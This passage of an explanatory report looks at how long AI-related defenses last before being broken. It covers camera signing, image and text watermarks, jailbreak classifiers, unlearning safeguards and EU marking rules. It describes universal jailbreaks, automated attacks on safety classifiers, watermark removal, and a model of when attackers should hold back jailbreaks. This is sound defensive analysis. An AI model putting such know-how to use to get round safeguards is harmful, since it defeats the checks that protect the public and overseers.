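A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the holder of a particular key signed it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a signature does not show that the record is true. Even a true record can mislead. If somebody photographs an AI-generated picture on a screen, the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to detect such cases by checking that the subject was three-dimensional.

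A signature may not cover the whole file, either. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location stored in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a viewing tool displayed the false location without a warning. The standard lets manufacturers leave such data outside the protected part of the file so that people can remove it for privacy.

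A missing record doesn't show whether a picture came from a camera or an AI generator. Many cameras never add a record, and C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms routinely remove or damage records when they resize pictures. Anyone who wants to hide that a picture came from an AI generator can also strip the record. As a partial remedy, a company can store a copy of the record online and put a watermark in the picture that links to the copy, and the EU wants AI companies to combine signed metadata with a watermark. But people can remove watermarks too. Software can also search for the stored record by the picture's appearance, though C2PA recommends that a person check the result because the match is approximate.

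Signing is therefore more useful for showing that a photograph is genuine than for exposing a fake. A news photographer wants people to believe the picture and so has good reason to keep the record attached, while someone passing off an AI picture as a photograph wants to remove it.

### The Z6III in August and September 2025

On August 27, 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware version 2.00 for its Z6III camera, the first Nikon product to sign pictures under the C2PA standard. The company offered the feature mainly to media organizations and creators who need a high level of trust. It said the feature would let users prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera.

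Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Z6IIIs, found that one of the camera's shooting modes could make it sign a picture whose content came from outside the camera. Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) made the flaw public on September 3. Nikon confirmed a problem on September 4 and suspended its C2PA service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The service had been open for nine days. Nikon had called the feature a beta, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), but anyone who registered could use it.

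Horshack's first demonstration was less damaging than it looked. The signed picture was a photo he had taken of a computer graphic with his other Z6III, which was not set up for signing. A Nikon camera had therefore taken it, and he could have made a similar signed picture by photographing the graphic with the signing camera. Over the following weeks he got the camera to sign a digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The colors were wrong, but no camera had taken that picture, so it clearly disproved Nikon's claim. The time-to-break was seven days if the first demonstration counts and about three weeks if only the second does.

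Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing certificates to more cameras, but cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon therefore emailed registered users to say that it would revoke every certificate issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), published on September 22, reports that the email went out late the week before, around September 18 or 19. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November, but that is probably wrong, because PetaPixel reports that Horshack's pictures were already failing in software set to check for revoked certificates.

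Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. It was still disabled almost a year later, on August 25, 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon released firmware version 2.01 on October 14, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include neither a repair to signing nor the return of the service. The delay is surprising because PetaPixel had suggested a fairly simple repair in which the camera would refuse to sign anything taken in the affected mode.

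### Revocation works only if software checks

Horshack exploited camera software that signed something it should have refused. He did not forge a signature, extract the private key or otherwise break the cryptography. Every signature still pointed to a certificate, so Nikon could withdraw trust from all the affected pictures at once without finding the forgeries or knowing how many existed.

But the software that checks pictures must also look for revoked certificates, and in September 2025 the available tools didn't do so by default. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that Nikon had no control over this. Horshack asked the developers of one widely available tool to turn the check on by default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

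The problem comes from the standard. Golaszewski and colleagues report that C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. In the permitted method, the software queries the authority about a single certificate, which can reveal whose picture somebody is looking at. The authority would learn much less if the software downloaded a list of all revoked certificates, but the standard forbids such lists.

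In April 2026, about seven months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues published the results of checking Horshack's AI picture with two tools, Adobe's and Verifieddit. Adobe's tool reported that the signature was valid, so an editor who relied on it would still have received the wrong answer. Verifieddit reported that the signature was invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

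### The cost to honest photographers

Nikon told users that the credentials on their pictures were no longer valid and "cannot be used as proof of provenance," according to the email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. This applied to honest pictures as well as forged ones, so a photographer who had signed a picture of a protest on August 30 lost the proof of its provenance. The original file or a witness might still support the picture, but signing it again would not restore the proof, because a new signature can't show that the camera recorded the scene on August 30.

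The C2PA standard can limit such losses by letting an authority revoke only some of a certificate's signatures, according to their time-stamps. If a thief copies a camera's private key on June 10, pictures time-stamped before that date can remain valid, and only later ones lose that status.

This could not have worked for the Nikon pictures, because the flaw had been in the signing feature since its release and there was no earlier period in which every signature was safe. C2PA also recommends storing proof that a certificate was in good standing when the camera signed, but a forged Nikon picture could have carried the same proof as a genuine one. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace a picture's time-stamp without detection, which would make it harder to separate genuine pictures from forged ones by date, even when the date of a theft is known.

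The damage was limited because the service was new. If someone had found the same flaw after three years, Nikon would have had to invalidate three years of news photographs or leave forgeries with valid signatures. A manufacturer facing that choice might well hesitate to revoke. Revocation affects fewer photographs when only one camera is compromised, because each camera has its own certificate and the authority can revoke that one alone.

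Photographers can also lose proof that an image is authentic without any attack. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a signed image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

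### Why watermarks and jailbreak filters are harder to withdraw

Watermarks have no comparable public revocation procedure. If people learned to forge SynthID reliably, Google could put a different mark in new pictures and make its detector ignore the old one. The detector would then miss every AI picture that really carried the old mark. Fact-checkers would have no public list of revoked marks to help them identify which earlier results to reconsider.

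After a break, revoking a signature is safer than turning off a watermark. A photograph with a revoked signature is in the same position as the many that no camera ever signed, and people can look for other evidence. Turning off a watermark removes the warning from pictures that need one. Revocation can still mislead viewers who read "invalid signature" as "fake picture."

A company can replace a jailbreak classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but the new classifier can't take back answers the model has already given. There was also no agreed way to withdraw trust in Fable 5's old safeguards alone, and the export controls of June 2026 took the whole model offline. When OpenAI withdrew its text detector, it added a note to the old announcement, and a student who had already been flagged would have had to find that note and show it to the school.

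### What C2PA requires

C2PA introduced an official trust list with version 2.0 of its standard in January 2024. Before the current system, viewing tools relied on an unofficial list that C2PA maintained internally. To get on the official list, a certificate authority must meet C2PA's certificate policy. A separate list covers time-stamp services.

The list is part of a conformance program for certificate authorities and for makers of products that sign or check files. Participants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they follow the rules, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that conform. C2PA sets several security levels for products that sign, with requirements for the signing key, the device or program that creates the record, and the picture before it is signed. The certificate authority reviews the product's design and current state, then writes the security level into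 the certificate, so a newspaper could choose to accept only pictures from products at a higher level.

Nikon's camera failed to protect the picture before signing it, but a written requirement to do so would not necessarily have exposed the flaw. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, certification depends largely on what makers report about their own products, and nobody examines how a product works or reads its source code. C2PA says the certification program allows outside testing, which is weaker than requiring it. Golaszewski and colleagues add that the program sets no security requirements for products that check files, so a conforming tool can still accept a revoked certificate.

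C2PA says version 2.3 of the standard improved how software validates data and detects tampering. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that this version, released in January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but they found that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, and they want C2PA to require independent security audits and checks for revoked certificates. Audits would take time and money, but the revocation check should be much easier to require, because the code for it already existed in September 2025 and developers only had to turn it on.

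## How long the defenses lasted, and what decided it

A flaw in Nikon's photo-signing feature became public a week after launch. Google's claim that SynthID image watermarks survive ordinary editing has held for more than three years. The table lists these and the other dated cases. Intervals run from the preprint or launch to the first reproducible public break, except where the table notes a dispute. "So far" means up to early December 2026.

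| Defense | Published | First public break | Interval | Sense of "broken" | Could it be patched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 2017 | None | About 9 years so far | Held, on a modest claim | By retraining |
| Seven other image-classifier defenses | By early 2018 | February 2018 | Probably months | Claim false from the start | Only with a new design |
| StruQ | February 2024 | October 2025 | At most 20 months | Adaptive attack succeeded | By retraining |
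| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | October 2025 | At most 3 months | Adaptive attack succeeded | By retraining |
| Constitutional Classifiers, public test version | February 2025 | February 2025 | Under a week | Universal jailbreak | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5, launch safeguards | June 2026 | June 2026, disputed | Days, or never | Narrow bypass, no known universal jailbreak | Yes |
| RMU | March 2024 | September 2024 | 6 months | Claim false from the start | Not in downloaded copies |
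| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 months | Claim too broad | Not in downloaded copies |
| Data filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | August 2025 | None agreed | 16 months so far | Cost of reversal disputed | Not in downloaded copies |
| Glaze | March 2023 | June 2024 | At most 15 months | Ordinary tools got around it | Not for pictures already saved |
| Nightshade | January 2024 | 2025 | 1 to 2 years | Software found and removed it | Not for pictures already saved |
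| Green-list text watermark | January 2023 | November 2023 | At most 10 months | Removal with little loss of quality | Only for new text |
| SynthID pictures, ordinary edits | August 2023 | None | 39 months so far | Held | Detector and new pictures |
| SynthID pictures, deliberate removal | August 2023 | August 2026 | At most 3 years | Removal in a test of 20 pictures | Detector and new pictures |
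| OpenAI's text detector | January 2023 | None; withdrawn July 2023 | Under 6 months | Low accuracy, no attacker | Yes, but OpenAI withdrew it |
| Nikon Z6III signing | August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 to 3 weeks | Camera signed outside content | Revocation, then new firmware |

The kinds of defense differ too much for an average of that column to mean much. Individual versions of jailbreak filters have lasted from hours to about a week once skilled people had a reason to attack them, though some versions have no publicly known universal jailbreak. The prompt-injection guards with firm dates lasted at most three to twenty months, measured to the date of their re-test. CaMeL is unbroken but has had little serious testing.

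Protections added to open models after training lasted four to six months, and filtering the training data has lasted longer. The two tools for artists lasted at most one to two years. Text watermarks have lasted at most ten months against someone trying to remove them, and picture watermarks at most three years. Text detectors can't be given a lifespan in the same way, because one can keep working on many new language models and then fail on the next. There is only one case for signed photographs, which is too few to give a range.

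### Counting the defenses that still stand

Any half-life calculated from such a list depends on how the unbroken defenses are treated. Leaving them out makes defenses look weaker than they are, but counting them as permanent successes is also misleading, since some are only a few weeks old.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients alive. Their usual answer is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which goes through the failures in order of time and asks, at each one, what share of the cases still under observation failed. The estimated chance of lasting beyond time t is

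S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over every break time tᵢ up to t

where dᵢ is the number of defenses that broke at tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still standing and under observation just before. An unbroken defense counts in n for as long as people have watched it. Then it drops out, without lowering S.

Here is the calculation for nine of the cases. The Fable 5 entry is for the repaired version, which went online on July 1, 2026. It drops out of the count after four weeks, when *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the model had withstood every attack its testers ran.

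| Time | Event | Standing just before | Factor | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Public version of Constitutional Classifiers and Nikon's signing break | 9 | 7/9 | 78% |
| 4 weeks | Fable 5 leaves, unbroken | 7 | none | 78% |
| 4 months | TAR breaks | 6 | 5/6 | 65% |
| 6 months | RMU breaks | 5 | 4/5 | 52% |
| 10 months | Green-list watermark breaks | 4 | 3/4 | 39% |
| 15 months | Glaze breaks | 3 | 2/3 | 26% |
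| 16 months | Data filtering leaves, unbroken | 2 | none | 26% |
| 39 months | SynthID (ordinary edits) leaves, unbroken | 1 | none | 26% |

The estimated half-life is ten months, when S first drops below one half. Leaving out the three defenses that survived and taking the median of the six that were broken would give five months.

The ten-month figure illustrates the method, but nine cases are too few for it to be quoted as the half-life of AI defenses. The standard error of S at one year, by the usual formula, is 17 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% interval from 5% to 73%. The nine cases also include kinds of defense that have little in common.

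Disputed cases affect the long end of the curve much more than the half-life. If the protein-model results of October 2026 count as a break of data filtering, S falls to 13% after 15 months instead of 26%, but the half-life is still ten months. If SynthID is judged by whether anyone can deliberately remove it, the last surviving defense breaks at 36 months and S falls to zero.

The method also assumes that defenses that leave the count would have lasted about as long as those that stay. This is doubtful for jailbreak filters, because a company is more likely to replace a version it knows to be weak. The versions that leave early may therefore be the ones closest to breaking, which would make S too high.

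### Defenses that nobody attacked

Several cases are in the table because a break made them well known, which biases it toward failures, and no formula corrects for this. Attackers also go after famous defenses first, while obscure ones can last for years because nobody tries to break them.

Most published defenses against adversarial examples have probably never faced a serious outside attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, searched about 600,000 preprints from ten years and found 1,652 that seemed to propose such defenses. They reported that later work had shown over thirty published defenses to be ineffective. Even if half of the 1,652 were false matches, only about one defense in twenty-five would have a published break. Many of the others are variants of adversarial training, so attackers may have had no reason to test them separately.

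Researchers generally don't consider breaking a single defense worth publishing. Carlini and colleagues point out that attack papers therefore tend to break eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once, so a defense's recorded lifetime can include a year or two before the next such paper appears. Failed attacks are rarely published, which can make defenses look weaker than they are, because a defense that three good teams tried and failed to break gets no credit for it.

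Old defenses can become impossible to test. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the code to run for only 46. The rest usually failed because software libraries had changed or the instructions were incomplete. Researchers are unlikely to record a break of a defense whose code no longer runs.

### Hours of expert work

The effort needed to break a defense is a better measure of its strength than how long it lasted. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing in which the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply an attack that got the earlier system to answer questions about biological misuse. The later system took more than seven hours, which the institute describes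 as a roughly 40-fold increase.

The comparison is evidence of progress, but the 40-fold increase is an unreliable measure of it. For the earlier system, the expert used a vulnerability that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude any time someone else spent discovering it. For the later system, the expert had to invent a new attack, which accounts for part of the increase. This difference still matters in practice, because an amateur can also use a public vulnerability, but the comparison doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder.

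The comparison covers only two systems, which UK AISI doesn't name. If different companies made them, the gap could reflect how much each company spent on safeguards as well as the passage of six months. The institute thinks investment decides robustness. Across the models in a public attack contest, performance on hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The timings also depend only on whether the model complied, not on whether its answers were accurate or a novice could use them.

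In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and gives other figures that show uneven progress. One model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours.

Later figures are mostly about hacking, so they don't extend the earlier ones. According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final fix because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error.

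OpenAI reports that a few months later, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and they could see each classifier decision in real time. People outside the company normally have none of this access. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks before launch, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

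The testers behind the leaderboard, however, found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, for less than an estimated $14,000. Both results can be right, because UK AISI had inside information and was attacking versions that OpenAI was still repairing. Tests within a couple of months of each other can therefore find that the same model breaks in hours or that it remains unbroken, and neither result is much use without a description of what the attacker knew.

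### How a jailbreak detector ages

Like detectors of AI-written text, jailbreak detectors can get worse without an attacker, because the jailbreaks people share keep changing. Piet, Chow and colleagues measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

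Whether that is slow or fast depends on the measure. The detector still caught more than nine in ten jailbreaks, so its detection rate had fallen by far less than half. But the number that got through had grown more than 25-fold, which a company handling thousands of attempts a day would notice.

Each week the researchers had the detector label the new prompts, then retrained it on those labels. Over the whole period it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the detector they never updated. Retraining on labels from people did no better. Self-labeling worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so the previous week's detector could still recognize nearly all of the new ones.

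Self-training needs an accurate detector to start with, though, because a detector that makes too many mistakes at first can relearn them every week. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, while one they never retrained caught 98.0%.

The continuously retrained detector also failed on new kinds of attack. It caught only 10% and 14% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers in two machine-generated families. A second system caught 51% and 79%. It takes a suspicious prompt, swaps in other harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers those too. Its performance did not decline over the ten months because it tests what a prompt does and ignores the wording. However, it was less accurate than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks.

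About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated, so the data are weaker than the phrase "real user interactions" in the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers took 76 distinct prompts from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and sampled them day by day according to the votes. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or try to get around it. The 5.5% therefore shows only how a detector performs over time as the popular jailbreaks change, and an attacker who adapts to the detector could defeat it on the first day.

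### Do AI agents shorten the interval?

If researchers leave most defenses untested because testing is tedious, AI agents that do the testing could break them much sooner after publication. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether agents can do this work. Each agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 pictures, and optionally the paper, and has to alter the pictures so that the defended classifier gets them wrong. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

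The benchmark has 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and 24 that experts rewrote as exercises for students. In early 2025, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of the 51 defenses (21%). It also broke 13 of the 24 exercises. An agent running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but did worse on the research code. A full attempt on one defense cost about $0.50 to $4.

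Most of the agents' failures came from messy code. In 20 of the 51 cases, the best agent couldn't get the defended classifier running in a usable form, and no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for one outdated software library. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defense made little difference, which suggests that they had more trouble carrying out attacks than thinking of them.

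Those scores are now badly out of date. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the length of software tasks that models can complete has recently been doubling about every 4.3 months. If that pace held, agents could handle tasks about 30 times as long in December 2026 as in March 2025. Agents have improved most at work like handling awkward code libraries, so an agent of late 2026 would very probably break far more than 21% of the research defenses.

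Automation has already reached commercial safeguards. UK AISI believes that its automated attack of February 2026 was the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

Defenders can also automate attacks, and they can run them before anyone else does. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end AI chip searching for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and 0% after repairs, though the 0% applies only to that one attack. A weakness that the developer finds before launch never enters a table like the one above, so cheap automated attacks could make well-funded safeguards last longer and academic defenses, whose makers rarely have such budgets,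 fail sooner.

### Attackers who wait

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, gives a reason to distrust long lifetimes. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the company to discover and block. A patient attacker might therefore save a good one for a more capable model, where it would be worth more.

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* turns this into a small model. Let Δ be the number of months an attacker waits, h the half-life of the jailbreak, and t the time in which AI capability doubles. The chance that the jailbreak still works after the wait is 2^(−Δ/h). Its value, if it works, is 1 + Δ/t, so a jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is

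U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/t)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + Δ/t = h/(t ln 2), and so the best delay is

Δ* = h/ln 2 − t, or zero if that is negative

If t is 4.3 months, METR's figure, a jailbreak with a half-life of six months is worth holding for 4.4 months, and one with a half-life of two months is worth using at once. Holding a jailbreak is worthwhile only if its half-life is longer than t ln 2, or about three months.

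Nobody has measured h for secret jailbreaks, and the answer depends heavily on it. The essay cites an estimate that unknown flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years. A jailbreak that durable would be worth saving for nearly seven years. But a saved jailbreak also has to work on the new model the attacker is waiting for, which may have stronger safeguards. On Fable 5's first day, the bug-bounty firm 0DIN found that 11 of its known jailbreaks worked, compared with 91 on the older Opus 4.8. If all 11 were among the 91, about one in eight had carried over before testing stopped. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks that attackers have kept secret may well survive better than ones a company could train against.

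The gain from waiting can also be small. In the six-month example, the best delay raises the expected value by only 22%, and the attacker accepts a 40% chance that the jailbreak stops working. Many criminals would rather take the money immediately, but the model doesn't account for impatience. If an attacker also values gains six months away half as much as immediate ones, the effective half-life drops from six months to three, and the best delay shrinks to about a day.

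The assumption about value matters just as much. The essay models value as growing by a fixed amount with each doubling of capability, and concedes that this could be wrong in either direction. If value instead doubles each time, then U(Δ) = 2^(Δ/t − Δ/h), which has no peak. An attacker should then wait forever if the jailbreak's half-life is above 4.3 months, and strike immediately if it is below. People do not behave in either of these ways, so the exact delays deserve little weight.

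According to the essay, some people who could build strong jailbreaks haven't bothered, because current models are still too weak to be useful to them. They will start when a model becomes good enough.

The effect on observed lifetimes depends on who breaks the defense. Academic researchers want to publish before their rivals, so they have little reason to hold anything back, and the dates for RMU, TAR and the prompt-injection guards are probably unaffected. The bias could be considerable for commercial safeguards. A year without a known break may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that capable attackers are saving their methods or haven't started yet. In that case, several safeguards could fail soon after the release of a much stronger model. The unbroken safeguards would be more likely to fail than they look, and S would again be too high.

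### What separates days from years

RMU and TAR outlasted the public version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers by months, but ranking the two kinds of defense by the effort needed to break them reverses their order in the table. Hundreds of people attacked Constitutional Classifiers in a single week, some of them for prizes, whereas the team that re-tested TAR mainly reran attacks from TAR's own paper. UK AISI also finds that open-weight models fall very quickly compared with well-defended closed ones.

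The dates in the table depend a good deal on when somebody capable became interested in breaking each defense. Many people wanted to remove Sora's visible logo, but most don't care about invisible marks, which has helped protect SynthID.

Access determines how fast an attack proceeds once it starts. The photographer who found Nikon's flaw could try things at home for as long as he liked and see each result immediately, and the contestants who beat Anthropic's filter had an automated grader. An attacker on the open internet gets slower and vaguer feedback, and may lose their account.

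The defenses that lasted longest also made narrow claims. Madry and colleagues claimed only limited accuracy against small changes, and Google's claim for SynthID, which has not been broken, covers only ordinary edits. Such defenses last partly because their makers promise so little, but a newspaper can still use a watermark like SynthID to catch careless fakes.

Jailbreak filters also work better when their subject is narrow. UK AISI suspects that subjects with few innocent uses are easier to defend, because the filter can be strict without annoying many people. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this. On deliberately difficult test cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous material in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. The two test sets may not be equally hard.

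Whether a defense could be patched had little to do with how long it lasted. A filter that Anthropic could repair was broken within a week, while Glaze lasted up to fifteen months. Patching matters after a defense is broken. Anthropic had a new classifier in front of Fable 5 about three weeks after the launch, but nobody can fix the downloaded copies of TAR.

There are too few cases to separate these influences properly, since a defense with a prize on it usually also has an owner who can patch it. SynthID may soon provide a better test. When Google opened its detector in October 2026, people who want to remove the mark got quicker feedback, but the technique and the promise about ordinary edits did not change. If access matters as much as the other cases suggest, reliable public tools for removing the mark should appear within months, and the mark should still survive screenshots.

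## What EU and Californian law ask of techniques that may fail

On August 2, 2026, the EU and California began requiring AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Neither law specifies a technique. Both require a strong mark only as far as one is technically feasible, so a company's duty depends on how well watermarks work at the time. Later that month, researchers published the first strong evidence that people can remove SynthID from pictures without ruining them.

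### Article 50(2) and the state of the art

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market. If the system generates audio, images, video or text, the provider must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make sure people can detect that it is AI-made. The provider's methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible," given the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art."

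The rule took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, and nobody has to mark material generated before August 2. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In guidelines published on July 20, the European Commission (2026) explained how it interprets these terms. A marking method is effective if it helps people distinguish AI-made content from other content, and interoperable if detection works across different companies' systems. Reliability is accuracy under normal conditions. Robustness is accuracy after the content has been altered, and the Commission explicitly includes alteration by deliberate attacks. A watermark that anyone can remove is therefore a legal problem, even if the detector always finds it in unaltered images.

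A provider doesn't have to use a method that isn't available yet, but it can't excuse a weak method by citing its own lack of money or staff, because the Commission treats feasibility as objective. The general cost of a method can still count. For example, simple metadata may be enough for a car's navigation system if the output can't leave the car.

Lawyers usually use "state of the art" to mean something less demanding than the newest research. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three standards in its 1978 Kalkar decision on a nuclear reactor. The lowest requires methods that most practitioners already accept. The middle one, "state of the art", requires the best methods shown to work, even if few people use them yet. The highest requires whatever is necessary according to the latest science, even if nobody can build it. The Commission's definition for the AI Act falls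 between the lower two. It requires a developed stage of technology, but one based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice.

This standard changes when techniques fail. Suppose three companies sell image watermarks, and nobody has publicly removed any of them. Then a research group releases a tool that removes the first company's mark but not the others. Once experts accept that result, good practice is to use one of the other two. A provider using the first mark has to switch, because the Commission expects providers to adapt continuously "in a timely and proportionate manner." A year later, another tool removes the remaining two. No mark on the market now withstands deliberate removal, so the law can't require one that does. The provider must still use a mark that survives ordinary edits, but its legal obligation is now weaker, even though the text of the law is unchanged.

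The definition leaves open how soon a new attack counts. A provider could argue that the August test of SynthID, which used 20 pictures, isn't yet a consolidated finding. That argument seems fair for a few months, but not if other researchers replicate the result. Official surveys of the field can't settle the question for long. The European Commission's (2026) study of the state of the art in marking images and video dates from May, three months before that test.

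The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation, which EU courts can overrule. On July 20 the Commission approved only their content, and they were to apply after formal adoption in all languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted.

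### The Code of Practice

Companies that want more definite instructions can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published on June 10, 2026. Six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, led the drafting. The Commission found the code adequate on July 8, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

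Regulators will mainly check whether a signatory follows the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to prove that its own measures are adequate, and the European Commission warns that different authorities will judge this case by case. A signatory can still be found in breach of the law, because under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organizations had signed by November 18, and 103 of those had signed the part on marking. The 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI or the image company Midjourney. The Commission also planned two task forces in which signatories would share methods and improve the techniques. Its page, updated on November 18, still listed them as "to be launched in September 2026," so it is unclear whether they have started.

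The Code requires at least two layers of marking as long as no single technique can meet all four legal requirements. One layer is signed metadata, like the records in C2PA photographs, and the other is an imperceptible watermark, though some content can't carry both.

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file such as a PDF | Required | Required, unless very short |
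| Free-form text over 200 tokens, such as a chatbot's answer | Not possible | Required |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required |
| Output that can't leave a product, such as a car's navigation system | One layer is enough | One layer is enough |

Marking pictures with both metadata and a watermark helps most against accidental loss. Suppose ordinary sharing strips the metadata from 80% of pictures and destroys the watermark in 5%. If these losses are independent, only 4% of pictures lose both. But someone who wants to pass off a fake will try to remove both, and because metadata is easy to strip, nearly all the protection then comes from the watermark.

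The watermark is the only mark for free-form text, and the drafters accept that it will be less reliable. Companies may restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators and journalists, until better methods arrive. The drafters chose 200 tokens as the shortest length at which current methods have even basic reliability. But the Code counts paraphrasing among the ordinary changes a mark should survive. In its inventors' tests, the green-list watermark took about 800 tokens on average to detect after people had strongly paraphrased the text. A company may therefore have to watermark a 250-token answer even though careful rewording would often hide the mark.

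A company may replace the two layers with another technique, possibly a single one, if it can prove to regulators that the technique does at least as well on recognized benchmarks. Until such benchmarks exist, it can rely on its own documented tests, which regulators may review. This keeps the Code from tying companies to the methods of 2026, but it also lets a company choose the test its new method must pass.

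### Attacks, tests and repairs under the Code

Commitment 3 of the Code covers the four legal requirements. For reliability, a company measures the detector's error rates on varied content, including material its own system didn't make. For robustness, it measures the same error rates after the content has changed. Ordinary changes include compression, screenshots, cropping, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning a picture.

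The Code's wording is weaker on deliberate attacks: companies must ensure that their marks "are robust" to ordinary changes, but need only ensure that resilience to attacks such as removal and copying "is assessed." Under a general provision, performance should also hold up against attacks, as far as that is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. The Code sets no passing threshold, and each company decides which attacks are plausible enough to test.

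Suppose one company tests its watermark against an old removal tool and reports that 98% of marks survive, while another uses the best tool available and reports 20%. The second company's watermark may be stronger, but its reported result looks far worse, and the Code sets no required survival rate for a regulator to compare with either result.

The Code also tells companies to measure resistance to attack by whether the detector can verify that nobody has tampered with a mark. This test suits forged marks, which the detector can examine. But a cleanly removed watermark leaves nothing to examine, so only the error rate will reveal the problem.

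The drafters use "will" for what signatories must do and "encouraged" or "may" for what is optional. They only encourage signatories to update the threat assessment frequently and to limit how many queries one person can send to the detector. However, a company whose output reaches the public must give the public, and therefore attackers, access to a detector. Hiring outside experts to attack the marks is also optional.

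Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a company must test its marks in realistic conditions before it puts a system on the market and "regularly thereafter." It must also monitor substantiated problems, whether its own staff or outsiders find them, and take "appropriate follow-up corrective actions." The Code doesn't define "regularly" or set a deadline for the correction. The Code may also become outdated between reviews. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission promises a review at least every two years, but Glaze and the green-list watermark were each broken in less time than that.

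### California's disclosure law

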